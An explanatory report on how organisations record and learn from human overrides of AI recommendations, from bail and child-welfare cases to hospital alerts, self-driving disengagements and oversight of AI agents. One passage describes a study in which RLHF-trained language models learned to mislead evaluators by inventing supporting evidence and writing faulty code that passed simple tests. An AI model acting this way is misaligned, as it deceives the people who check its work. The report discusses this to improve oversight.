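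For diagnostic tasks, the office can repeat the double review it used to test the criteria sheet, but also hide the AI's output from the second reviewer. The two reviewers may still make the same mistake.

Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals without extra checking, but not wrongful payments, because people have no reason to appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. If reviewers uphold 1,000 refusals, 100 of those claimants appeal and 40 win, at least 4% of the refusals were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because many people with a good case never appeal. It is probably lower than the 40% success rate among appeals, because people with a good case are presumably more willing to appeal.

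The best outcomes to wait for are those that someone records regardless of what the reviewer decided. For example, a tax return shows a claimant's income whether or not the office paid her. But by the time the return arrives, the vendor may have replaced the model that produced the recommendation.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, is the most thorough attempt to deal with selective labels in override data. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of a new arrest and, separately, on the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for the rest. Judges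 overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge may override because she is worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct, or because she is more lenient than the people who set its cut-off. To separate the two, the researchers held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the rate if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

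The algorithm's side of this comparison includes people whom judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place came before different judges more or less by chance, which let the researchers compare judges. For a given range of risk scores, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Several judges were already close to 100%, so the line didn't have to extend far. If the researchers had assumed that none of the detained people would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

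With the estimate, the figure was 90%. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The study also found that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard errors are 6 points for the 90% figure and 14 points for the 69% figure, so the 69% figure could easily be off by 25 points or more.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so their override rates could not have identified them. They also had similar years of experience. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, and no other characteristic predicted performance. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

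The differences between judges don't seem to be due to luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the second half. But the researchers say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable, even though the judges averaged about 610 cases each.

The conclusions rest on debatable assumptions. The study treats preventing misconduct as the judges' only goal at a given release rate. The law in that city requires this, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests or when they weighted offences by social cost. But a judge might release a mother because her children would otherwise be alone. The study also counts a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay his bail, so whether a decision appears as an override can depend on how much money he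 had. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, treats the finding about the better judges as suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

The 90% figure is also a poor guide to reviewers in general, because these judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the algorithm's inputs. They usually decided from a short report before the hearing, and the hearing itself generally took less than five minutes.

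### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Workers on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information. They decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised a family's administrative records as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicted removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a mandatory screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

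The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Its database queries had returned zeros for certain facts, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high, though most were only slightly off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls in which workers saw a score and were free to decide, then compared them with the scores the workers had seen. The fault had in effect created a large set of seeded errors, which an ethics board would not have allowed researchers to introduce deliberately.

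| Calls | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Marked as mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, and too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on screen, and correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers overrode the mandatory label more often when it was wrong, and they investigated many of the families whose risk the tool had understated. They screened in calls that should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

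The workers weren't ignoring the tool, although ignoring it completely would have produced much the same pattern, because a family in real danger gives other signs of it. When the tool arrived, the screen-in rate for calls that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. The workers most likely used the score along with the call and the family's records, which they could still open and which the fault hadn't affected. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well.

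The study doesn't establish how many of the overrides were right. A correct score is only a better prediction, and a family with a low score may still need a visit. When investigators visited families with scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had chosen well. But selective labels are a problem here too, because investigators never visited the families that workers screened out, so the figures omit any child whom the hotline wrongly left alone. Even when the label was wrong, workers went along with it 57% of the time.

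A more recent trial avoided much of the problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a family. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of child-protection workers could consult a similar risk score, with a sample of 4,681. When the score was available, the teams looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. Children whose cases were assigned to teams with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams investigated no more families overall. The teams moved their investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but did not simply follow the score.

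Random assignment makes this result easier to trust than the others, but the trial only compared workers with the tool to workers without it. It had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills therefore relied on modelling to conclude that workers with the tool probably do better than the tool by itself. If they are right, counting disagreements with the score as mistakes would have penalised workers for some of their best decisions.

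It is unclear why these workers seem to have added so much more than the bail judges did. The workers met in groups of about five, looked up each family's history and discussed it. This could plausibly explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

### Breaking the figures down

Analysts usually want to know more than the office's overall results. If specialists check all 296 of Team A's overrides and sort them by reason code, they might find the following.

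| Reason code | Overrides | AI was wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage counted twice | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Household changed during month | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| Wrong month's payslip used | 66 | 40 | 61% |
| My judgement of the evidence | 60 | 15 | 25% |

The vendor should look at the double-counted wages, because the reviewers are nearly always right about them. In the last row, the reviewers were right in 25% of their overrides, which is well above the 10% threshold that the office set for overriding a refusal. If these were refusals, catching the 15 errors justified the 45 mistakes, and the row is no reason to take away the reviewers' discretion. An analyst should still read the 60 written reasons, since a few reviewers may have made most of the mistakes.

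Comparing model versions requires more care. Suppose the vendor replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3 at the start of summer, and the override rate rises from 3.0% to 4.1%.

| | Version 4.2, spring | Version 4.3, summer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims without seasonal income | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) | 105 of 7,000 (1.5%) |
| Claims with seasonal income | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) | 300 of 3,000 (10.0%) |
| All claims | 300 of 10,000 (3.0%) | 405 of 10,000 (4.1%) |

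Reviewers override the new version less often for both kinds of claim. The overall rate rises only because there are three times as many seasonal claims in summer. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The office can correct for it by applying the summer rates to the spring's mix of claims, which gives an override rate of 2.35% for version 4.3. The new version may still not be better, since reviewers may have overridden it less often because they were more tired in July.

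Differences in case mix also make it unfair to compare reviewers. A specialist who receives all the self-employed claims will override more than a colleague who receives none. Randomly assigning claims within each type solves this, but small samples remain a problem. If one reviewer was right in 15 of 30 overrides and another in 20 of 30, the 95% confidence intervals are 33% to 67% and 49% to 81%, which overlap too much to justify a reprimand. If an office tests 20 equally good reviewers in this way, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will fall outside the 95% range by chance.

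Comparisons between groups of claimants matter most but often have the least data. Suppose reviewers override 6% of recommendations about recent immigrants and 3% of the rest. The system may err twice as often about immigrants, or reviewers may be quicker to second-guess it. They may also be missing more errors about immigrants. To distinguish these possibilities, the office needs to know what share of overrides were correct for each group, and to audit the recommendations reviewers accepted for each group. *Man and machine* describes sentencing research in which age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. Such a finding is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which departures were wrong.

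If immigrants make only 200 claims a month and 4% of the recommendations are wrong, reviewers have just eight errors to catch. Reviewers who catch half of all errors in the long run will catch two or fewer of the eight in about one month out of seven, so it is better to pool a year of claims before drawing conclusions. Even a large trial can include too few people from one group. Grimon and Mills advise more caution about their results for Black children, who made up 4% of their sample.

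### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide a rare example of public override data. For more than a decade, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report every "disengagement", in which the self-driving mode shut off because the technology had failed or a test driver needed to take over for safety. The annual reports listed the date, place and cause of each disengagement and the miles each car had driven.

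Reporters and companies used these figures to rank developers. Waymo (2019) announced a rate of 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles. Apple's rate for the same year was about 872 per 1,000 miles, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, so its drivers were taking over almost once per mile on average. In 2019 Apple reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or fewer than nine per 1,000.

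A change in reporting made Apple's cars look a hundred times better in a year. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that the company at first reported every kind of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, then switched to counting only important ones halfway through 2018. Waymo also reported selectively, but its method was more sophisticated. It told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, simulated what the car would have done without them, and left out the cases in which nothing bad would have happened. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* says this is probably the right approach, but notes that no other company had explained its method.

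Waymo's simulations address the selective labels problem. When a driver takes the wheel, nobody sees whether the car would have braked in time, and a simulation can provide an estimate. But Waymo decides how the simulation works, and it benefits if more takeovers are judged unnecessary. At a benefits office, the vendor would have the same conflict of interest if it decided which overrides count as errors by its system.

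Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use these reports as an example of data that serve one purpose reasonably well and then get used for another. They explain that a disengagement isn't the same as a lack of safety, and that companies tested on different roads, in different conditions, and with their own criteria for what to record. Dividing disengagements by miles driven helps, but a mile on an empty suburban street is hardly comparable to one in central San Francisco.

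The public ranking may also have affected how companies tested. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt of Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, argued that it encouraged companies to choose easier places to drive. He also said his drivers sometimes took over just to be courteous to other motorists. Vogt had an interest in discrediting the figures, though Cruise later said it was proud when its own rate improved.

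The reports also left out a growing part of the driving, because companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the last annual release under the old rules. The DMV repeats in that release that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

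California dropped disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the other duties. Companies must report total miles and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Most of these duties also cover commercial service, which the old ones did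 not.

Braking and blocked lanes are better measures for comparison, because a sensor or a bystander can detect them without knowing why a driver acted. The count of system failures still depends on someone at the company judging that the system failed. Regulators will also no longer hear about takeovers in which nothing malfunctioned, such as when a driver had a bad feeling about a cyclist. Most of those takeovers were probably unnecessary, but the companies would be unwise to stop recording them for their own engineers.

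## How do overrides lead to corrections in the AI system?

An override corrects a single decision but leaves the underlying fault in the system. Until somebody finds and fixes that fault, reviewers will keep correcting the errors it causes one at a time, and they will miss some.

Suppose the benefits office introduces a new claim form on a Monday. The old form asked for last month's income, but the new one asks for the total for the last three months. A woman who earns €900 a month writes €2,700. The system treats this as her monthly income and recommends refusing her claim because the monthly limit is €1,500. By Tuesday evening, the system has recommended refusing 300 claims on the new form, and reviewers have overridden 34 of those recommendations.

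### From 34 overrides to a diagnosis

Software can detect the cluster overnight by comparing the latest count for each reason code with its usual count. If reviewers normally select "wrong income figure" ten times a week and the overrides are unrelated, chance alone will produce 20 or more in only about one week in 290. An office that monitors ten codes like this will have a false alarm about every seven months. The office should also count overrides by form version and type of claim, because a cluster on a rare type can be too small to notice in the totals.

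The next step is triage, which is easy in this case. Under the criteria sheet, the team leader may suspend recommendations for one type of claim after five refusals with the same fault in a week. She suspends them for the new form on Wednesday morning, before anyone knows the cause. If the refusals turn out to be right, the office will have lost some staff time, whereas waiting could leave more families without money. A less serious fault, such as a misspelt street name in the letters, could wait for the next meeting. The threshold of five makes sense only for new faults, because a known fault that the vendor hasn't repaired might reach it every week.

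A specialist then works out 20 of the 34 claims from the payslips, without seeing the system's answer or the reviewers' reasons, and finds that 18 of the claimants qualify. She also checks a random 50 of the 266 refusals that reviewers accepted and finds that five of those claimants qualify too. This suggests that reviewers missed about 27 wrong refusals, so the office has to recheck all 266.

The same overrides could have at least six causes, and each needs a different repair.

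| Diagnosis | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The import software puts the three-month total in the field for monthly income. | Correct the import software |
| Model | The field is right, but the model learned from old forms and treats the total as one month's income. | Retrain the model with examples of the new form |
| Prompt | The instructions tell a language model to compare box 7 with €1,500, and box 7 now holds the total. | Rewrite the instructions |
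| Interface | The system correctly refused because of savings, but the screen gives income as the reason. | Correct the screen |
| Criterion | The law now uses a three-month average, but the criteria sheet still uses the latest month. | Revise the sheet and tell reviewers |
| Reviewer | Two reviewers missed the briefing and look only at the latest payslip. | Retrain them and reopen their overrides |

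In the last three rows the system's refusals are right, and changing the model would only do harm. The specialist's check has largely ruled out these cases. An analyst can tell the first three apart by following one claim through the log to see which field holds the figure from the form. In this example the woman's €2,700 is in the field for monthly income, so the error is in the import software.

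*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of diagnosis for an AI assistant that answers questions from supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory. When an answer fails, the software first checks for a broken tool. It then checks whether the passages the assistant retrieved were sufficient to answer the question, and whether the information existed anywhere in the documentation. If the documentation contains the answer but the assistant didn't retrieve it, the search needs repair. If the documentation doesn't contain the answer, somebody has to write the missing page. The software attributes the failure to the model only if the assistant had enough information and still answered incorrectly.

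Experts reviewed the software's diagnoses and used their corrections to improve its rules. The share of 2,174 answers that the software could not diagnose fell from 41% to 14%. On 52 test cases not used to make the changes, it agreed with the experts on 40, up from 35.

### Testing and releasing the repair

The specialist's confirmed claims become regression tests, cases that every later version of the system must get right. The office also needs control cases, whose results the repair should not change. If an engineer makes the import software divide every income by three, all the wrongly refused claims will pass, but the system will also grant claims on the old form to people who earn €4,000 a month. Testing a few hundred old-form claims would reveal this error at once.

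Testing is harder if the system uses a language model, because its answers can vary without any repair. In the repair experiments at Argonne, an unchanged assistant gave a different result for roughly a quarter of individual questions when it was run again. Jiang and colleagues therefore counted a repair as effective only if it made more difference than rerunning the unchanged version. They accepted three of the 12 changes they tested on their diagnostic software. One change to the assistant's instructions reduced needless follow-up questions, but it also made the assistant skip some it should have asked. None of the knowledge repairs had yet reached the live system, so the gains come only from tests.

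After the tests, the benefits office can release the repair in stages. The corrected system first runs without showing reviewers its recommendations while they decide new-form claims by hand. It then makes recommendations for a tenth of these claims, and finally for all of them. The office keeps the old version ready to restore. It also tells reviewers which fault it has repaired and asks them to report any recurrence. Reviewers who are told this may stop looking for the fault, so overrides can fall even if the repair didn't work.

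### What hospitals found in override comments

Some of the best published evidence on finding faults this way comes from hospitals, though most of it concerns fixed rules rather than machine learning. For example, a rule may show an alert when a patient takes a certain drug and is overdue for a blood test, and a doctor who dismisses the alert can type a comment. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher happened to notice that some of these comments were very angry. Colleagues looked into the alerts and found that some were broken.

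Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then searched for such faults systematically. Of the 282 rules that showed an alert between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments each, with 36,369 comments among them. One researcher read up to 50 comments for each of these rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second checked the conclusions. They classified 62 rules as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement, together 27% of all 282 rules.

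The researchers classified a rule as broken if even one of its alerts contradicted the rule's logic, so the 27% doesn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. The figure is also a minimum, because they didn't investigate rules with few comments.

The comments often identified the fault. One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but also produced an alert when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the repair, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the database listed that drug under "alpha/beta blockers". A third called for blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops. Correcting that rule did not significantly reduce its alerts.

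Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways to decide which rules to investigate first. Ranking rules by how often doctors left comments put eight faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than the average of 12 expected from a random order. Ranking them by the number of words and punctuation marks that suggest irritation put 16 in the top 20, and using a simple text classifier put 17 there. The hospital group decided the classifier wasn't worth the extra work. It chose to email all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with those that suggested irritation highlighted.

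*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this routine at the same hospital group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The two organizations received 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022, and staff reviewed new ones every business day. One user wrote that a patient had "already received beta blocker". The drug was again carvedilol, which was missing from another list. Adding it cut that alert's firing rate by 97%. A regression test for carvedilol would have caught the omission before any doctor saw the alert.

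In another case, staff accidentally released a version of an anaesthesia alert that appeared for every adult patient. They fixed it within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 encounters. They first learned of the error through a feedback button on the alert, which reached the team faster than the help desk did. When clinicians didn't understand why sepsis warnings were appearing, the team added the reasons to the screen. The warnings appeared as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found them better. These are selected successes, and the study did not measure whether patients fared better.

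Comment review also depends on people writing useful comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 68% of 13,461 free-text reasons in two Saudi hospitals were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) used override counts to look for faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic. They found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Reviewing the software alone would have missed the problem, because technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The hospitals had just ended universal masking, and nurses at the site with most of the overrides thought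 infection-control staff were responsible for checking isolation. The team recommended sending the alert silently to those staff, but did not report what happened afterwards.

### Overrides as material for the system to learn from

One correction to the import software fixed the form fault. Other errors are too varied for a single correction, and developers may want to use the overrides to adjust the system more generally.

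The simplest correction is to change a threshold. Suppose the system refuses claims with a score above 0.70, and an audit of 200 refusals with scores between 0.70 and 0.75 finds that 60 were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would prevent those 60 wrong refusals but cause 140 wrong payments. If a wrong refusal is nine times as harmful as a wrong payment, the change would reduce the harm from the equivalent of 540 wrong payments to 140.

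Written instructions or stored examples can also correct a language model without retraining. *VeriPhy (2026)* tests this with a system that looks for physical flaws in the output of AI world models. After its developers added lessons from flaws that people had recorded but the system had missed, it found 375 of 502 flaws in new cases, compared with 340 without them. *The Digital Apprentice (2026)* proposes a framework that would start with stored corrections, because they take effect within hours and are easy to remove, and would retrain the model only after enough had accumulated.

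Stored instructions need maintenance too. In *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, Andrikopoulos (2026) argues from his own practice as a systems engineer that people should keep versions of these instructions, watch whether the error returns, and retire outdated ones. For instance, an instruction to divide the income on a form by three would cause wrong payments as soon as the office went back to asking for one month's income.

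SF Express, a logistics company, turns corrections into explicit rules. Its auditors review every appeal about liability for damaged parcels, as they did before the AI system was introduced. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five similar errors trigger a new round of rule changes. The team works out whether a rule is missing, wrong or in conflict with another, and keeps a change only if it doesn't cause errors in past cases that were decided correctly. On 993 cases, the resulting rules were 79.6% accurate, compared with 72.7% for the language model they replaced.

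Approving every appeal would have scored 74.6%, which makes that result less impressive than it sounds. On a separate set of cases, the rules scored 77.3% and approving everything scored 76.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rules do find some appeals that the company should reject, while approving everything finds none. In an earlier round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70% because the screen showed the current liability code, which the auditor might just have changed. Logging the original code would have avoided the confusion.

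When a reviewer edits a text, developers have more choices. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits (2026)* describes three. If a reviewer rewrites an AI-drafted letter, developers can train the model to imitate her version. They can also use her version and the original as a preference pair, so that the model learns which is better. Or they can penalize the model based on the amount of editing, so that it learns to write drafts that people change little.

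In a pilot at Airbnb described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), forty customer-support staff compared two AI-drafted replies in each case, recorded whether they used one and why, and identified information that the AI had lacked. After the company retrained its models on records from more than 5,000 cases, a score for helpfulness rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and staff used the drafts 4.5% more often. Retraining instead on labels that people had made outside live work raised the score to 0.691, so the live records account for about two-fifths of the gain in helpfulness.

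The pilot suggests that raw logs should not be used for retraining. An automatic filter removed 34.5% of the records before the company retrained the model that writes replies. In another test, training only on which reply staff preferred made the model more helpful but worse at citing the right documents. The citations improved again when the researchers kept only replies that staff had used.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues' *CARE* (2026) reports a larger improvement at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery business. An outside AI model inspects customer-service conversations and separates the service model's errors from faults in its instructions or tools. Keeta then retrains the service model on the first wrong decision in each failed conversation, and a person approves each release. Over five rounds, the rate of confirmed bad cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, below the 4.60% rate of GPT-5.4, which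 the service model was meant to replace. However, accuracy in simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. Keeta found the failures through an AI model's inspection, not through reviewers' overrides, so the result doesn't show that an override log would work as well.

### When corrections teach the wrong lesson

In the Keeta project, a model trained on a small set of preference pairs learned to hand customers over to human staff immediately, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. A benefits system that learns from overrides could similarly learn to escalate every claim as the safest course.

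Overrides also cover only the errors that reviewers notice. In the comparison of override rates, Team B left 536 wrong decisions, while the system alone would have left 400. If the vendor uses all of Team B's final decisions as labels, it will train the system to imitate a worse decision-maker. Having specialists check the team's overrides would remove the 216 mistaken ones, but the 320 system errors that the team accepted would remain.

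Even a good override may correct only part of an error. *Who Taught the Robot That? (2026)* describes robots that learn from people who nudge their movements. If a user moves the robot 30% of the way towards the action she wants, the recorded correction is still 70% the robot's own action. Similarly, the Greek teachers who adjusted a wrong mark left close to half of the error in place, and a grading system that learned from their marks would learn the remaining error. A driver who takes over from a self-driving car late may also not show what the car should have done earlier. *Improving While Deployed (2026)* adjusts the training examples from before the takeover, and reports better results in simulated driving than with direct imitation of the driver.

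Reviewers' prejudices can enter the training labels in the same way. If reviewers overturn refusals more readily when the claimant writes a fluent letter, the retrained system will grant more of these claims and reviewers will override it less often. A manager could easily mistake the lower override rate for progress, even though claimants who write poorly fare no better than before.

Training a system to win approval could also make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with rewards meant to imitate human judgements. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but on one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from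 41% before the training. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

These models were small and are now outdated, and their rewards did not come from an override log. But a vendor that counts every accepted recommendation as a success would use a very similar reward. It is safer to reward the system for answers that a specialist has confirmed, and to use seeded cases to check whether reviewers miss more errors after each update.

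The ICO's toolkit warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce errors it would not otherwise have made. Organisations should have documented controls against this, keep the provider's and the deployer's review processes separate, and test the process on a sample of decisions.

The toolkit also calls for reviewing a bad reviewer's decisions again, but this does not undo what the system has already learned from them. *Who Taught the Robot That?* logs who made each correction to its robots and saves a copy of the system before each update. With such records, developers can return to an earlier copy and repeat the training without one person's corrections. The benefits office could ask its vendor to do the same, though retraining a large model this way may be expensive.

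Three further safeguards would prevent much of the harm:

- A specialist decides the right answer before any override becomes a training label, and does the same for a random sample of acceptances.
- The office keeps a test set that nobody uses to design or train a new version. Once the vendor has seen the form-change claims, they can show whether that fault has returned but not how accurate the system is in general.
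- The vendor can restore the previous version. In *Pioneer Agent (2026)*, an automated system for improving small language models went back to its first version when further training made results worse. It also left a mislabelled example out of the training data.

### The review meeting and the decision to suspend

The routine below is a suggestion for the benefits office. With about 300 overrides a month, an analyst has only about 14 to read each working day.

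| When | Who | What they look at | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Analyst | Every new override and its written reason | Open a fault report or alert the team leader |
| Weekly | Team leader, analyst, specialist | Unusual clusters and open faults | Suspend one type of claim or order a check |
| Monthly | Head of office, those three, a reviewer, a compliance officer, the vendor's engineer | The audit of 200 recommendations, seeded cases, test results for repairs | Suspend or restart the whole system, approve a release, close a fault |

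An urgent fault shouldn't wait for a meeting, so the team leader can suspend one type of claim on any day, and the head of the office can suspend the whole system when the audit reaches its agreed limit of 16 errors. Each fault also needs a named person responsible for it. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that alerts at the Mayo Clinic needed someone in the clinical practice who remained responsible for them after they were introduced.

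People will hesitate to suspend a system if they have no other way to do the work. If deciding a claim by hand takes 15 minutes instead of five, 10,000 claims need about 17 full-time staff instead of five or six. The office might manage this for one type of claim but not for all. The ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long to use it while developers repair the system. The benefits office might arrange to borrow caseworkers for two weeks and decide in advance which claims they would handle first.

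The contract between the office and the vendor should state what each will send the other. For every confirmed fault, the office can supply the model version, the relevant input with the claimant's identity removed, the system's output and the right answer. The vendor can reply with its diagnosis, a description of the change and the test results, and warn other customers whose systems may have the same fault. The office should withhold its untouched test set from the vendor and run the final test itself, because the vendor benefits if a repair looks successful.

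A fault may remain after its report is marked "closed". Jiang and colleagues at Argonne examined support tickets and found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved. Before closing the form fault, the benefits office should require the regression tests to pass and then check a random sample of live refusals on the new form. If none of 300 has the fault, the office can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of all refusals on the form. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should also confirm that the office has rechecked the 266 accepted refusals and paid every claimant who qualified.

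## How does review change when an AI agent acts rather than advises?

An AI agent carries out a task itself, using tools such as email, databases and payment software. Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to recheck the 266 refusals that reviewers accepted before anyone found the form fault. For each claim, the agent reads the documents, works out the income, emails the employer if a payslip is missing, corrects the record and orders a payment if the claimant qualifies. If each claim takes 12 actions, the agent will take about 3,200 actions in total.

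Small error rates matter much more in a sequence this long. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, calculates that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure is nearer 37%, and for 3,200 steps it is about 4%. This assumes that errors are unrelated and that every error matters, though some, such as opening the wrong page of a file, do no harm. Errors can also be related, because an agent can build on its own mistakes. Fortune (2026) describes AWS research in which agents that reasoned for too long without checking their surroundings formed false assumptions about them and acted on those. The benefits agent might assume that an employer had received its email when the message had bounced, and close the claim because no reply came.

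When an agent acts rather than advises, a mistake such as a wrong payment takes effect at once instead of waiting for someone to act on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop switches and rollbacks may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible, and that oversight can cost so much that it removes the main advantage of using an agent. If the benefits agent had to ask permission for everything, someone would have to answer 3,200 requests to settle 266 claims.

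### Approval, interruption and later review

A person can supervise an agent before it acts, during the task or afterward, and what counts as an override differs at each stage.

| Form of review | What happens | Override | Not an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The agent waits until a person allows or denies the action. | She denies the action or changes it. | She allows it as proposed. |
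| Interruption during a task | A person watches the agent work and can stop it. | She stops it because an action or approach is wrong. | She stops it because she already has what she needs. |
| Review afterwards | A person checks the finished work. | She undoes or replaces the result. | She finds an error that nobody can undo. |

Many agents also offer a "don't ask again" button. Pressing it changes the routing rule, so the office shouldn't count later actions as approved by a person. An agent may stop on its own to ask a question, which is closer to escalation than to an override because nobody has rejected anything.

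The most detailed published figures on how people supervise agents come from the AI company Anthropic, and mainly cover Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which runs commands and edits files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, users had received enough help to continue alone. An organisation that counted every interruption as an override would therefore greatly overstate the agent's mistakes.

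### What experienced users do differently

When Anthropic collected these data, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking each action beforehand, so that they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing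 to trust the agent from the start.

In agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the involvement figures are upper limits.

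A user may rarely interrupt an agent because it deserves her trust, because she has learned to give clear instructions, or because she has stopped watching. Among Anthropic staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone wouldn't explain both changes. In other settings, as with override rates, someone has to audit the uninterrupted work to tell the causes apart.

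### One dangerous command among many safe ones

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure proves that people aren't reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do disagree when asked about the direction of the work. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user changed their mind.

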